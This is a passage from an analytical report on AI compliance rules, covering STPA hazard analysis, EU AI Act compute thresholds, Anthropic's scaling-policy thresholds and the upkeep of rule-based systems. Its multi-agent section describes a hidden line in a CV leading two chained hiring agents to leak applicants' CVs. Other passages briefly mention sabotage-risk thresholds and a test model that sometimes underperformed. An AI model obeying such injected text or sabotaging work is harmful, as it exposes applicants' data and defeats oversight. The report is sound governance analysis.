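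System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researchers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, starts from the harm. It treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations in it, and looks for places where control over that system could break down. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted the method to AI. Its four steps could look like this for the manager's use of the assistant:

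| Step | Hiring example |
|---|---|
| Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system | A qualified applicant loses a fair chance. The hazard is a shortlist that leaves out qualified people without anyone noticing. The boundary is the employer's hiring process. |
| Draw who controls what, and what feedback they get | The HR director sets the manager's deadline, the manager instructs the assistant, and the assistant returns a list. Nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed. |
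| Find unsafe control actions | The manager rejects everyone below tenth place before opening their CVs. |
| Explain how each could happen | The manager believes that the assistant has weighed every CV carefully, and the deadline leaves no time to check. |

An unsafe control action has five parts: who acts, what they do, how the action goes wrong, in what circumstances, and which hazard it leads to. An action can be unsafe in four ways: someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. A diagram with five control actions gives an analyst 20 starting points, far fewer than the combinations in VAIR. The analyst still has to imagine the circumstances in which each becomes dangerous, so the method guides the search but may still miss hazards.

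Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found three common types of unsafe action. The first came from malfunctions, such as a pump that releases too little insulin. The second came from poor design or misuse, such as a badly chosen threshold for blocking harmful images. The third came from poor coordination, as when developers receive incomplete safety requirements or have no time to act on them before a launch.

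An attribute list can leave out how an organization uses the software, as the sepsis case shows most clearly. The system only sends an alert, and a doctor makes the decision. But if the hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, the software in effect controls their decisions. An entry such as "a human makes the final decision: yes" would be the same with or without that requirement. The applicant ranker's role could change in the same way if an employer told its recruiters to interview only the top ten, even though the software and the vendor's documents stayed the same.

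These case studies show that analysts can use STPA on very different kinds of AI, but they are weaker evidence of how many hazards it finds. The lead author carried out the analyses and used the same three cases to develop the guideline for adapting the method. The other authors reviewed the work, and the lead author checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Rismani and colleagues do not claim to have listed every way things could go wrong.

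The method also takes far more effort than a questionnaire. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Few companies would do this for every office use of an assistant.

STPA, too, is hard to apply to a system with no fixed purpose. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for analysing an image generator, because an analyst could not tell which hazards anyone inside it could control. They therefore analysed how artists make and publish a particular storyboard. Khlaaf similarly concluded that general models have so many possible applications that assessing their risks is intractable unless someone first defines the conditions in which the system will operate.

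### Several agents

An employer might try to comply with the Rule of Two by dividing the work between two agents. The first reads CVs and applicant records and writes a summary of each candidate, but cannot send anything. The second has access to the mailbox and can write to people, but receives text only from the first agent, which the employer considers trustworthy. Each agent has only two of the three properties, so a tool that assesses each agent on a separate form would approve both. But if the first agent copies the hidden line into a summary, the second receives a stranger's instruction, and the pair can leak the CVs just as the single assistant could.

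This example follows from the wording of the rule. It shows that two approved agents can form a dangerous pair, but not how often this happens. Meta's example of an agent that writes code inside a company offers a partial remedy, because the developers there filter data by its original author. If the employer recorded the original author of every piece of text, the summary would still count as a stranger's words after the first agent had rewritten it. The employer would have to maintain this record across all its agents, including any bought from other companies.

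EU law has no separate category for AI agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, so the existing rules apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

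The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. This includes agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A part that would be exempt alone loses its exemption if the whole arrangement influences key aspects of the decision. It can keep the exemption if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines the case.

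In a chain of hiring agents, the results would probably be as follows.

| Agent | Sold separately | As part of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Organises CVs into a database | Exempt | Part of the high-risk system if the ranking relies on the database |
| Ranks the applicants | High-risk | High-risk |
| Books interviews with the people chosen | Exempt | Can stay exempt if it is separable and does not affect the choice |

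The Commission wants to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk label by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons welcomed the clarification as particularly helpful for AI agents, but noted that providers need sound legal judgement that others can trace.

A compliance tool could automate part of this test if its description of a system included the connections between agents. The AIRO ontology already lets an analyst list a system's components and attach a risk to any of them. A rule could then trace data from the database to the ranking and extend the high-risk label to both. A person would still have to judge whether the interview scheduler is "genuinely separable".

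The legal test also covers only combinations with a high-risk purpose. Suppose the employer uses the two agents for customer complaints instead of job applications, and a hidden line in one complaint makes them leak all the other complaints. The hazard is the same, but the purpose may fall outside Annex III. If it does, the classification rule correctly returns "not high-risk".

Agents that choose their own tools may use different connections from those listed on the form. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the three properties they involve whenever an agent calls them. Software could then allow the action, block it or request a person's approval. The check would happen at the moment of use, when the actual combination is known, but it would still detect only the interaction that the rule describes.

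## Do thresholds on compute and test results work better than descriptions?

The recruitment rule and the Rule of Two both depend on what someone declares about a system, such as its purpose or its access to email. The provider of a general assistant often cannot declare these things correctly because it does not know what its customers will do. Some newer rules therefore use a measurement of the model itself, and apply a duty or safeguard when that measurement exceeds a threshold. The threshold may be an amount of computing or a score on a test of dangerous abilities.

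### The compute threshold in the EU AI Act

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. Testing every model for this would be slow, so the Act uses the computing that went into training as a stand-in for capability. In plain words:

```
IF   training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations
THEN presume that it has high-impact capabilities,
     and so poses systemic risk
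```

A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common approximation for language models is:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the assistant's model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

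Even this calculation requires choices about what to count. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token comes to 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations on the same 15 trillion tokens, half as much as the smaller model. The Act counts cumulative compute, so the developer must also add later rounds of training, in which a model may learn from its own attempts at problems. The formula does not cover the compute used to produce those attempts. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that this phase has required increasing amounts of compute since late 2024.

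A model above the compute threshold is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider can argue that it lacks them, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other criteria, including its benchmark results and how many businesses use it.

The main advantage of this rule for a general assistant is that nobody has to state its purpose. The "high-risk" label depended on what the provider had written in its contracts and on its website, but those descriptions don't affect the amount of compute. The developer also knows the figure early, because it has to reserve and pay for the machines before training starts. The calculation takes minutes, and there is little to dispute unless the total is close to the threshold.

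### Why compute is a weakening guide

The main objection to compute thresholds is that training compute no longer predicts capability well. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or let a model do more computing each time it answers. The last requires no additional training. In Ansari's illustration, a model that answers in one pass might need 10²⁶ training operations to gain an ability that a model that reasons at length or tries many answers could gain with 10²⁴. The EU threshold is 10²⁵, so only the first model would exceed it.

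Goemans and colleagues report that a technique for combining many attempts brought a Qwen model with four billion parameters level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These results show that extra computing when a model is used can close the gap on some tasks, but not that smaller models match larger ones on every task.

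Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a method known as distillation. The small model gains some of the large one's ability, but the formula doesn't count the compute used to train the large one. And as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses models as capable as those it once caught.

Ansari lists the EU threshold as still in force in September 2026. In the United States, an executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump has since revoked the order. The United Kingdom's emerging code is less prescriptive and has no statutory force. None of the three places a duty on the computing a model does when people use it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and uses no fixed compute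 thresholds.

Ansari nevertheless considers compute useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look. This is a sensible use of an easily obtained number, as long as nobody assumes that a model below the threshold is safe. The threshold matters very little for the four hundred job applicants, because models far above or below 10²⁵ can rank CVs fairly or unfairly.

### If-then commitments on capabilities

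Testing what a model can do comes closer to the hazard than counting operations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its rules for this in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, has four thresholds, all for catastrophic risks. In plain words, the one for known weapons is:

```
IF   the model can significantly help people with basic technical
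     training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
     that could cause catastrophic damage
THEN keep filters on its use, control who is exempt from them,
     keep looking for ways around them,
     and protect the model from theft
```

Anthropic's own experts assess the model and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision.

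OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 version graded dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical", and Google DeepMind's defined "critical capability levels" for each type of risk. Like Anthropic, both companies decided for themselves whether their models had reached a level.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, shows how such rules work in practice.

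| Threshold | Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known weapons | Hard to be sure, so treated as crossed | Applied the protections |
| Replaces the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Not crossed | Restricted access to some biology capabilities anyway |
| Could commit sabotage in a high-stakes setting | Applies | Judged the risk no higher than in its August report |
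| Automates or dramatically speeds up research | Not crossed | Gave its reasons |

In the first two rows, Anthropic applied safeguards that did not follow from its verdicts, first when it was unsure and again when it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. This was cautious and probably wise, but a program that applied the written rule to the company's own verdict on novel weapons would have left out the extra restrictions.

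The verdicts do not follow from test scores either. For novel weapons, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to find new ways of resisting engineered pathogens, to see whether they could match world-leading experts. It also compared the model with 57 people on a task of modelling and designing RNA sequences. But the policy sets no score at which a model "functionally substitutes" for an expert. Anthropic based its conclusion on the model's weaknesses, such as a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

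The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the same verdict on the next model, Mythos 5.2, but thinks such decisions ultimately rest on "vibes". In a similar exercise with that model, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz (2026) asks in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* what higher score would have crossed the threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave up tests that it had specified in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The company now has to make a case about the model's abilities. This avoids tying the rule to an outdated test, but brings back the open texture that a measurement was supposed to remove. Whether help is "significant" is as hard to settle by calculation as whether choosing unpaid extras is "recruitment".

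### Changes to the rules

Anthropic has also changed both halves of its rules. In May 2026 it rewrote the condition for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old condition was that a model could "significantly help" with such weapons. The new condition looks harder to meet, because a model can help a team significantly without replacing any of its experts. Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold under the new wording.

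Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. It now separates what it plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe.

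In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic could make these changes without the agreement of any outside authority. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company.

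### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to being numerical. It addresses the worry that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that all the other dangers arrive very quickly. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

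In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much compute and become 3 times as efficient at using it, which together is worth a 9-fold increase in compute. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so the increase would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Anthropic took several attempts to define what has to double to cross the threshold. Readers could not tell whether the February version meant the speed of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the speed of progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research much faster but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

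Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

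METR also estimated, in its own 11-week study of Anthropic, that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. With this much uncertainty, a regulator could not tell whether a company at 1.97 had crossed a threshold of 2.

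In September Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, because it saw no sustained doubling attributable to AI and judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Mowshowitz rejects the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate. Outsiders can hardly tell who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

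By February 2026, Anthropic's models scored so high on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its threshold had been crossed, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic wrote that month that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

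A wrong decision about this threshold can also prevent the outside review that would check it. The policy requires that review only if a model crosses the threshold and the public report leaves out important information. If Anthropic mistakenly decides that a model is below the threshold, the requirement never applies, much as a false entry for the applicant ranker's purpose stops every later rule from applying. The damage is smaller in Anthropic's case because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review anyway and the company gave METR access voluntarily.

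### Capabilities that arrive after release

A threshold applied at release also works only if the developer can find out what the model will be able to do. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that this is becoming harder because of "non-model gains", improvements that do not come from a better underlying model. The employer in the hiring example could produce all three of the main types they describe.

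| Type of gain | Example from Goemans and colleagues | What the employer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inference: more computing per answer | A four-billion-parameter model matches larger ones | Have the assistant compare every pair of CVs, which takes 79,800 comparisons |
| Systems: tools, instructions and other software around the model | Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a model with a code browser and debugger, finds an unknown security flaw | Connect the assistant to the recruitment mailbox |
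| Assets: data or equipment that the developer lacks | A government adds classified data on software flaws | Add confidential records of past hires |

These gains cost little compared with training a new model. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and tools, and once someone has designed a good one, others can copy it freely. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. The problem may get worse as models improve, because a capable model can make better use of an elaborate set of tools than a weak one can.

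Goemans and colleagues concede that most software built on advanced models does not meaningfully extend what AI can do. They also take seriously the objection that the underlying model may remain the main limit on performance. They collect striking cases and call for better ways to measure how much such software adds, so their paper does not establish how often a verdict at release turns out to be wrong.

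It does show that such a verdict depends on the set-ups the testers tried. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. They would also add monitoring after release, and rules for the systems that people build on models and for the cloud services that run them.

The mailbox leak shows why rules for whole systems are necessary. The employer created the dangerous combination by connecting the assistant to the mailbox, possibly months after the provider had finished testing. That connection changed neither the model's training compute nor its score on a weapons test.

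Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable is for the general public, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for users Anthropic has vetted. A rule that tests only training compute has to give both the same result. Anthropic's policy requires it to report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly available models, so assessment continues after release, but its staff still have to guess what customers will build with those models.

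Regulators could instead attach duties to the use of a model. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict computing at the time of use, and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None would be adequate against a technically highly skilled state that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run. For example, a hiring manager's requests contain applicants' personal data.

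### Hazards that nobody tests for

Even a good test of a known danger can give a falsely low score, because a model may have an ability that the test fails to bring out. Anthropic ran several of its weapons tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training, so that refusals would not lower the scores. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions.

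Tests, like hand-written rules, cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. Anthropic's four thresholds concern catastrophes, and the company deals with other harms through separate policies. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a general test for bias in answering questions, but none of the four thresholds depends on the result.

The assistant's provider could set its own threshold for hiring. It could take 200 CVs, submit each once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and block ranking requests if the average position differed by more than five places. This would protect applicants even if the provider didn't know who the employer was and the manager never filled in a form. A declared purpose can't do that, which is the best argument for relying on test results instead of descriptions.

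But the test would detect only the difference that the provider varied. The assistant could rank both versions of every CV equally and still put everyone who had taken a year off through illness near the bottom. The provider would record a perfect score, and the ranking feature would stay on.

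## How fast do the rules go out of date, and what does upkeep cost?

A rule or test that was right when someone wrote it can become wrong later. The best-documented example is XCON, DEC's program for configuring VAX computers, which performed well for years but needed constant changes. Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years, about half of them changed every year, and the program was becoming harder to change.

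### Keeping XCON up to date

| Date | Rules in XCON |
|---|---|
| 1980, on delivery to DEC | About 750 |
| About a year later | About 1,000 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| 1989 | About 17,500 |

The first three figures come from Polit. The last comes from Stefik (1995), who says about 40 per cent of the rules changed each year. Stefik uses the name XCON for the original program together with XSEL, which helped salespeople assemble orders, so the last figure may include rules from both.

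Half of 6,200 rules is 3,100 a year, or about 12 every working day. Forty per cent of 17,500 is 7,000, or 28 a day. Much of this work came from DEC's own products. R1's catalogue grew from 420 components when the six experts tested it to more than 31,000 by 1989. XCON stored facts about each component, such as the power and cables it needed, in a separate database. The catalogue had more components than XCON had rules, so many components evidently did not need their own rule.

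The rules were hard to change because they depended on one another. According to Stefik, XCON processed an order in six stages. It began by looking for missing parts and chose most of the cables at the end, because their length depended on where everything was placed. The designers arranged the stages so that a later decision would rarely overturn an earlier one, so early rules had to check for conflicts that might arise several stages later. An engineer who changed how XCON made a late decision therefore also had to find the early rules that checked for conflicts with it.

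Another cause, according to Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, was that nobody had properly specified what each rule was for. R1 also preferred the most specific matching rule, so adding a condition to one rule could change which rule ran first.

DEC responded with RIME, a new rule-based language and programming method, and began to rewrite XCON in it. Programmers had to name each small decision, such as choosing a part's cabinet or its position inside, and write the procedure for it in one place. In the old program, these procedures were scattered and sometimes duplicated. For every decision, the new program proposed possible actions, eliminated the worse ones, selected one and carried it out.

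A compliance tool could define the profiling test once, since the test is the same in all eight areas of Annex III. A court ruling that changes its meaning would then require only one edit. If the developer instead copies the test into the rules for recruitment, lending and policing, someone may forget to update one of the copies.

It is unclear how much effort RIME saved. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential while DEC was still writing the new version, so their paper doesn't cover the following years. RIME could make each change easier but not reduce the number of changes, because DEC kept launching new products.

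Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, but he gave no figure. DEC's experience suggests that much of this cost came from training people. The engineers who maintained XCON had no time to maintain XSEL too, so DEC had to train others. It later set up a programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship, so a new maintainer needed about a year of training.

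### Changes in the law

Rules about AI can go out of date because the law changes, because people learn more about the risks, or because AI systems gain new capabilities. The history of the AIRO ontology gives some idea of the effect of legal changes. Golpayegani and colleagues developed it while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and revised it through seven versions of the text, from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 to the final version of July 2024. They describe the changes to AIRO's concepts and relations as minimal, and mostly limited to definitions taken from Article 3.

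AIRO also had to follow international standards. A standard on AI terminology led to revisions of its definitions in 2022, but one on AI risk management required no changes in 2023 because it relied on definitions AIRO already used. More revisions are likely because the Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026 and the European standards bodies have missed the deadline for publishing all the harmonised standards, which will explain in detail how companies can meet the Act's requirements.

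A single amendment can affect several connected rules. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 mention the Omnibus's new starting dates for high-risk systems, but the next paragraph still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off date for systems already on the market. The Omnibus moved that date too, to 2 December 2027. The Commission wrote the draft before the Omnibus took effect, so it may have been describing the law then in force. But a tool built from both paragraphs would now give the applicant ranker's vendor the right starting date and the wrong cut-off date. If the vendor first sold the ranker in October 2026, the tool would wrongly report that the high-risk rules will apply to it even if its design never changes.

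### Growing lists of risks

Catalogues of AI risks have grown quickly. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks, listed 777 risks from 43 frameworks when Slattery and colleagues introduced it in *The AI Risk Repository* in August 2024. Golpayegani and colleagues report that it listed 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks in 2026.

The number of known risks has probably not doubled, because different frameworks can list the same risk under different names. Newer frameworks may also split risks more finely. If the original entries have stayed the same, the 31 added frameworks contributed an average of about 30 entries each, compared with 18 for the first 43.

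Someone still has to read the new entries to find the few that require a new rule. At ten minutes each, 948 entries would take an expert about four working weeks, or less with a language model's help, which a company that sells compliance software can afford. Deciding which attributes of a system should trigger a warning about each risk takes more judgement, and a longer catalogue does not provide that information.

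A rule can also need revision when neither the software nor the law has changed, because experience shows that it was too optimistic. Spanish police officers could raise the score that VioGén gave a victim of domestic violence. A compliance tool might treat this as an adequate safeguard, assuming that officers would correct scores that were too low. But Golpayegani and colleagues cite a 2022 audit that found officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs.

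### New capabilities

AI capabilities have changed much faster than the law. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

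The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

These scores do not measure how many compliance rules have become wrong. The recruitment rule depends on a system's purpose, so it still applies when a much more capable ranker replaces the old one. Rules that assume AI cannot do something are more likely to go out of date. Suppose a developer in 2025 left out any warning about unsupervised work by AI office assistants, because hardly any assistant could finish a whole project alone. A year later, that reason would no longer hold for many projects. The developer would be more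 likely to notice if the tool recorded the assumption, its date and the evidence for it next to the rule.

### How often to review the rules

Suppose that half of a tool's rules go out of date in a year, at a constant rate, and that each review corrects every stale rule. If t is the number of years since the last review, then:

> stale share = 1 − 0.5ᵗ

This gives 16 per cent after three months and 50 per cent after a year. The average is lower, because few rules are stale soon after a review. If T is the number of years between reviews, then:

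> average stale share = 1 − (1 − 0.5ᵀ) / (T × ln 2)

The natural logarithm of 2 (ln 2) is about 0.693, so the average for a yearly review is 1 − 0.5/0.693, or 28 per cent.

| Time between reviews | Stale just before a review | Stale on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 75% | 46% |
| One year | 50% | 28% |
| Three months | 16% | 8% |
| One month | 6% | 3% |

The calculation assumes that all rules are equally likely to go out of date and that reviewers never miss one. It also assumes that every change corrected a rule that had gone out of date. That probably overstates the problem for XCON, since engineers also changed rules to extend the program or fix old mistakes. The result depends heavily on how quickly rules go out of date. If only a tenth did so in a year, a yearly review would leave about 5 per cent stale on average.

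AT&T used a program called PROSE to configure telephone equipment. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the rate of change for some products approached XCON's 40 to 50 per cent a year. This is weak evidence about compliance tools, because both programs had to keep up with hardware catalogues. But a list of AI models and the tools they can use probably changes in a similar way, whenever a supplier releases something new.

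A statute usually stays the same for a long time and then changes in several places on one day. Wright and colleagues thought the real problem was that their engineers could not control when products changed. A compliance developer cannot control when a new law arrives either, but usually gets more warning. The Commission mentioned the Omnibus's new dates in May, about two months before they took effect, so a developer could have prepared the update and switched to it on the day the dates took effect. A developer who reviewed the rules every June would have kept the old dates until June 2027. It therefore makes more sense to review legal rules whenever the law changes than at fixed intervals.

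### The yearly review of Annex III

The AI Act provides for a yearly review of the high-risk uses in Annex III. The European Commission can add, amend or remove uses through delegated acts, which change parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. It can change the exceptions in Article 6(3) the same way.

A year between reviews of Annex III is a long time compared with the recent pace of AI. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to 70.3 per cent in eight months, so a new ability could appear and spread between two reviews. If people used it for something dangerous that was not in Annex III, a tool that reported "not high-risk" would still be legally correct. Developers of a tool that lists hazards cannot wait for the Commission, so they need to review the tool's rules more than once a year.

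### The changelog of a public checker

Rules also need upkeep when the law stays the same. The Future of Life Institute's changelog for its EU AI Act compliance checker lists updates on two dates in March 2024, then none for just over a year. During that gap, the final text appeared, the Act entered into force and its first duties began to apply. The institute then listed 18 changes between April and July 2025, although nobody had amended the Act since its publication.

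Some of these changes filled gaps. The duty to ensure that staff know enough about the AI they use, called AI literacy, began on 2 February 2025. The institute added it to the checker on 15 April, ten weeks late. On 25 April, it added the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, more than three months before they began to apply.

Other changes corrected mistakes. An authorised representative is a person or company in the EU that a provider based outside the EU appoints to act for it. Until April 2025, the checker treated these representatives as providers and so listed the wrong duties for them. Until July, it also showed importers and distributors duties that apply only to high-risk systems, even if their system was not high-risk.

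In late August 2026, about a month after the Omnibus took effect, the checker's page still listed the text of 13 June 2024 as its basis, and the latest changelog entry was from July 2025. One FAQ answer on the page still listed the fines from the European Parliament's negotiating position, with a top fixed amount of €40 million. The Act as adopted in 2024 set that amount at €35 million.

The institute built the checker voluntarily and offers it for free, so a commercial tool may be more up to date. Most companies that use a checker could not easily tell whether it is current. The changelog helps because a user who sees that the last entry is a year old knows to look for later amendments.

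### Can layers confine the changes?

Ontology developers can reduce upkeep by separating the concepts that rarely change from those that change often. Golpayegani and colleagues began with a single ontology, which became harder to manage and reuse as it grew, so they kept the general concepts and relations in AIRO and moved the specific terms to VAIR. New standards and new versions of the Act left the general concepts largely unchanged but kept adding specific ones.

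This helps in everyday maintenance. VAIR's editors could add a capability such as "reads text from strangers" without changing AIRO, because AIRO's existing relation between a system and its capabilities would still work. Similarly, engineers could add a component to XCON's database without always adding a rule.

But AIRO's stability is weak evidence that verdicts stay correct, because concepts such as "purpose" and "risk" are so general that hardly any amendment could make them wrong. A verdict depends on more specific terms and on the rules that use them. For example, legislators removed some purposes from Annex III during the negotiations, but Golpayegani and colleagues kept them in VAIR to make it more comprehensive. A system is therefore not necessarily high-risk just because its purpose is listed in VAIR, and somebody has to keep updating the rules that select the right purposes.

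AIRO also leaves out one of the largest changes to the Act, the separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added these duties during the negotiations, as the Commission's 2021 proposal had none. Including them would have been a much harder test of whether the core could stay the same.

The Data Privacy Vocabulary did need restructuring when it expanded to include AI. A community group of the web standards organisation W3C maintains the vocabulary, which originally dealt mainly with the processing of personal data. The group divided it into modules, then used concepts from AIRO and VAIR to create two new modules and expand two others. It updates the vocabulary regularly, which could spare individual developers some work. So far, however, Golpayegani and colleagues have found only two studies that use AIRO through the vocabulary.

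Compliance tools have no shared knowledge base. Each developer translates the Act separately, so every developer has to make the same update after an amendment. AT&T had a similar problem with its product information. The official version was in engineering drawings, but staff had reworked it into paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which often no longer matched the drawings. PROSE replaced the reworked versions with one knowledge base that salespeople, engineers and customer service staff all used.

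PROSE also checked its knowledge base for contradictions, which Wright and colleagues found very helpful for maintenance. A similar check in a compliance tool would catch two different starting dates for the same high-risk rules, but not an outdated date that was the same everywhere.

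## Can language models write, apply or replace the rules?

Much of the work of maintaining a compliance tool is reading. Someone has to read the amended Act, the new guidance and the vendor's documents, and then change a rule or an entry on a form. Language models read quickly and cheaply, so they could take over a lot of this work in three ways.

| What the model does | Problem it eases | What the tool gives up |
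|---|---|---|
| Drafts rules from the legal text | Updates are slow and need experts | The rule runs the same way every time, but may contain a choice of interpretation that nobody noticed |
| Fills in attributes from documents | Entries are missing or too crude | Two runs may extract different facts, although a program can still prove that the verdict follows from them |
| Judges compliance directly | The rules use vague terms or do not cover the case | The verdict may change between runs, and the model's stated reasons prove nothing |

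### Drafting rules

*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports mixed early results from using language models to translate provisions of United States tax law into Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program. The models quickly produced usable code, but it had many errors, and similar prompts produced inconsistent results.

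A lawyer can correct visible errors, but an interpretation that looks reasonable is harder to catch, as Vernie and Grabmair (2026) found in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*. They had nine language models turn ten EU provisions into trees of yes-or-no conditions. A solver, a program that searches for facts satisfying a logical formula, then looked for every case in which two versions of the same provision gave different verdicts. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare disagreed on at least one case. Even among the pairs that shared the most structure, 58 per cent disagreed somewhere, so a lawyer could not assume that two drafts that look alike would give the same verdicts.

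One disagreement concerned Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data such as facial features. An exception mentions both lawfully acquired datasets and law enforcement. The test case was a company that sells police forces software for inferring race from faces.

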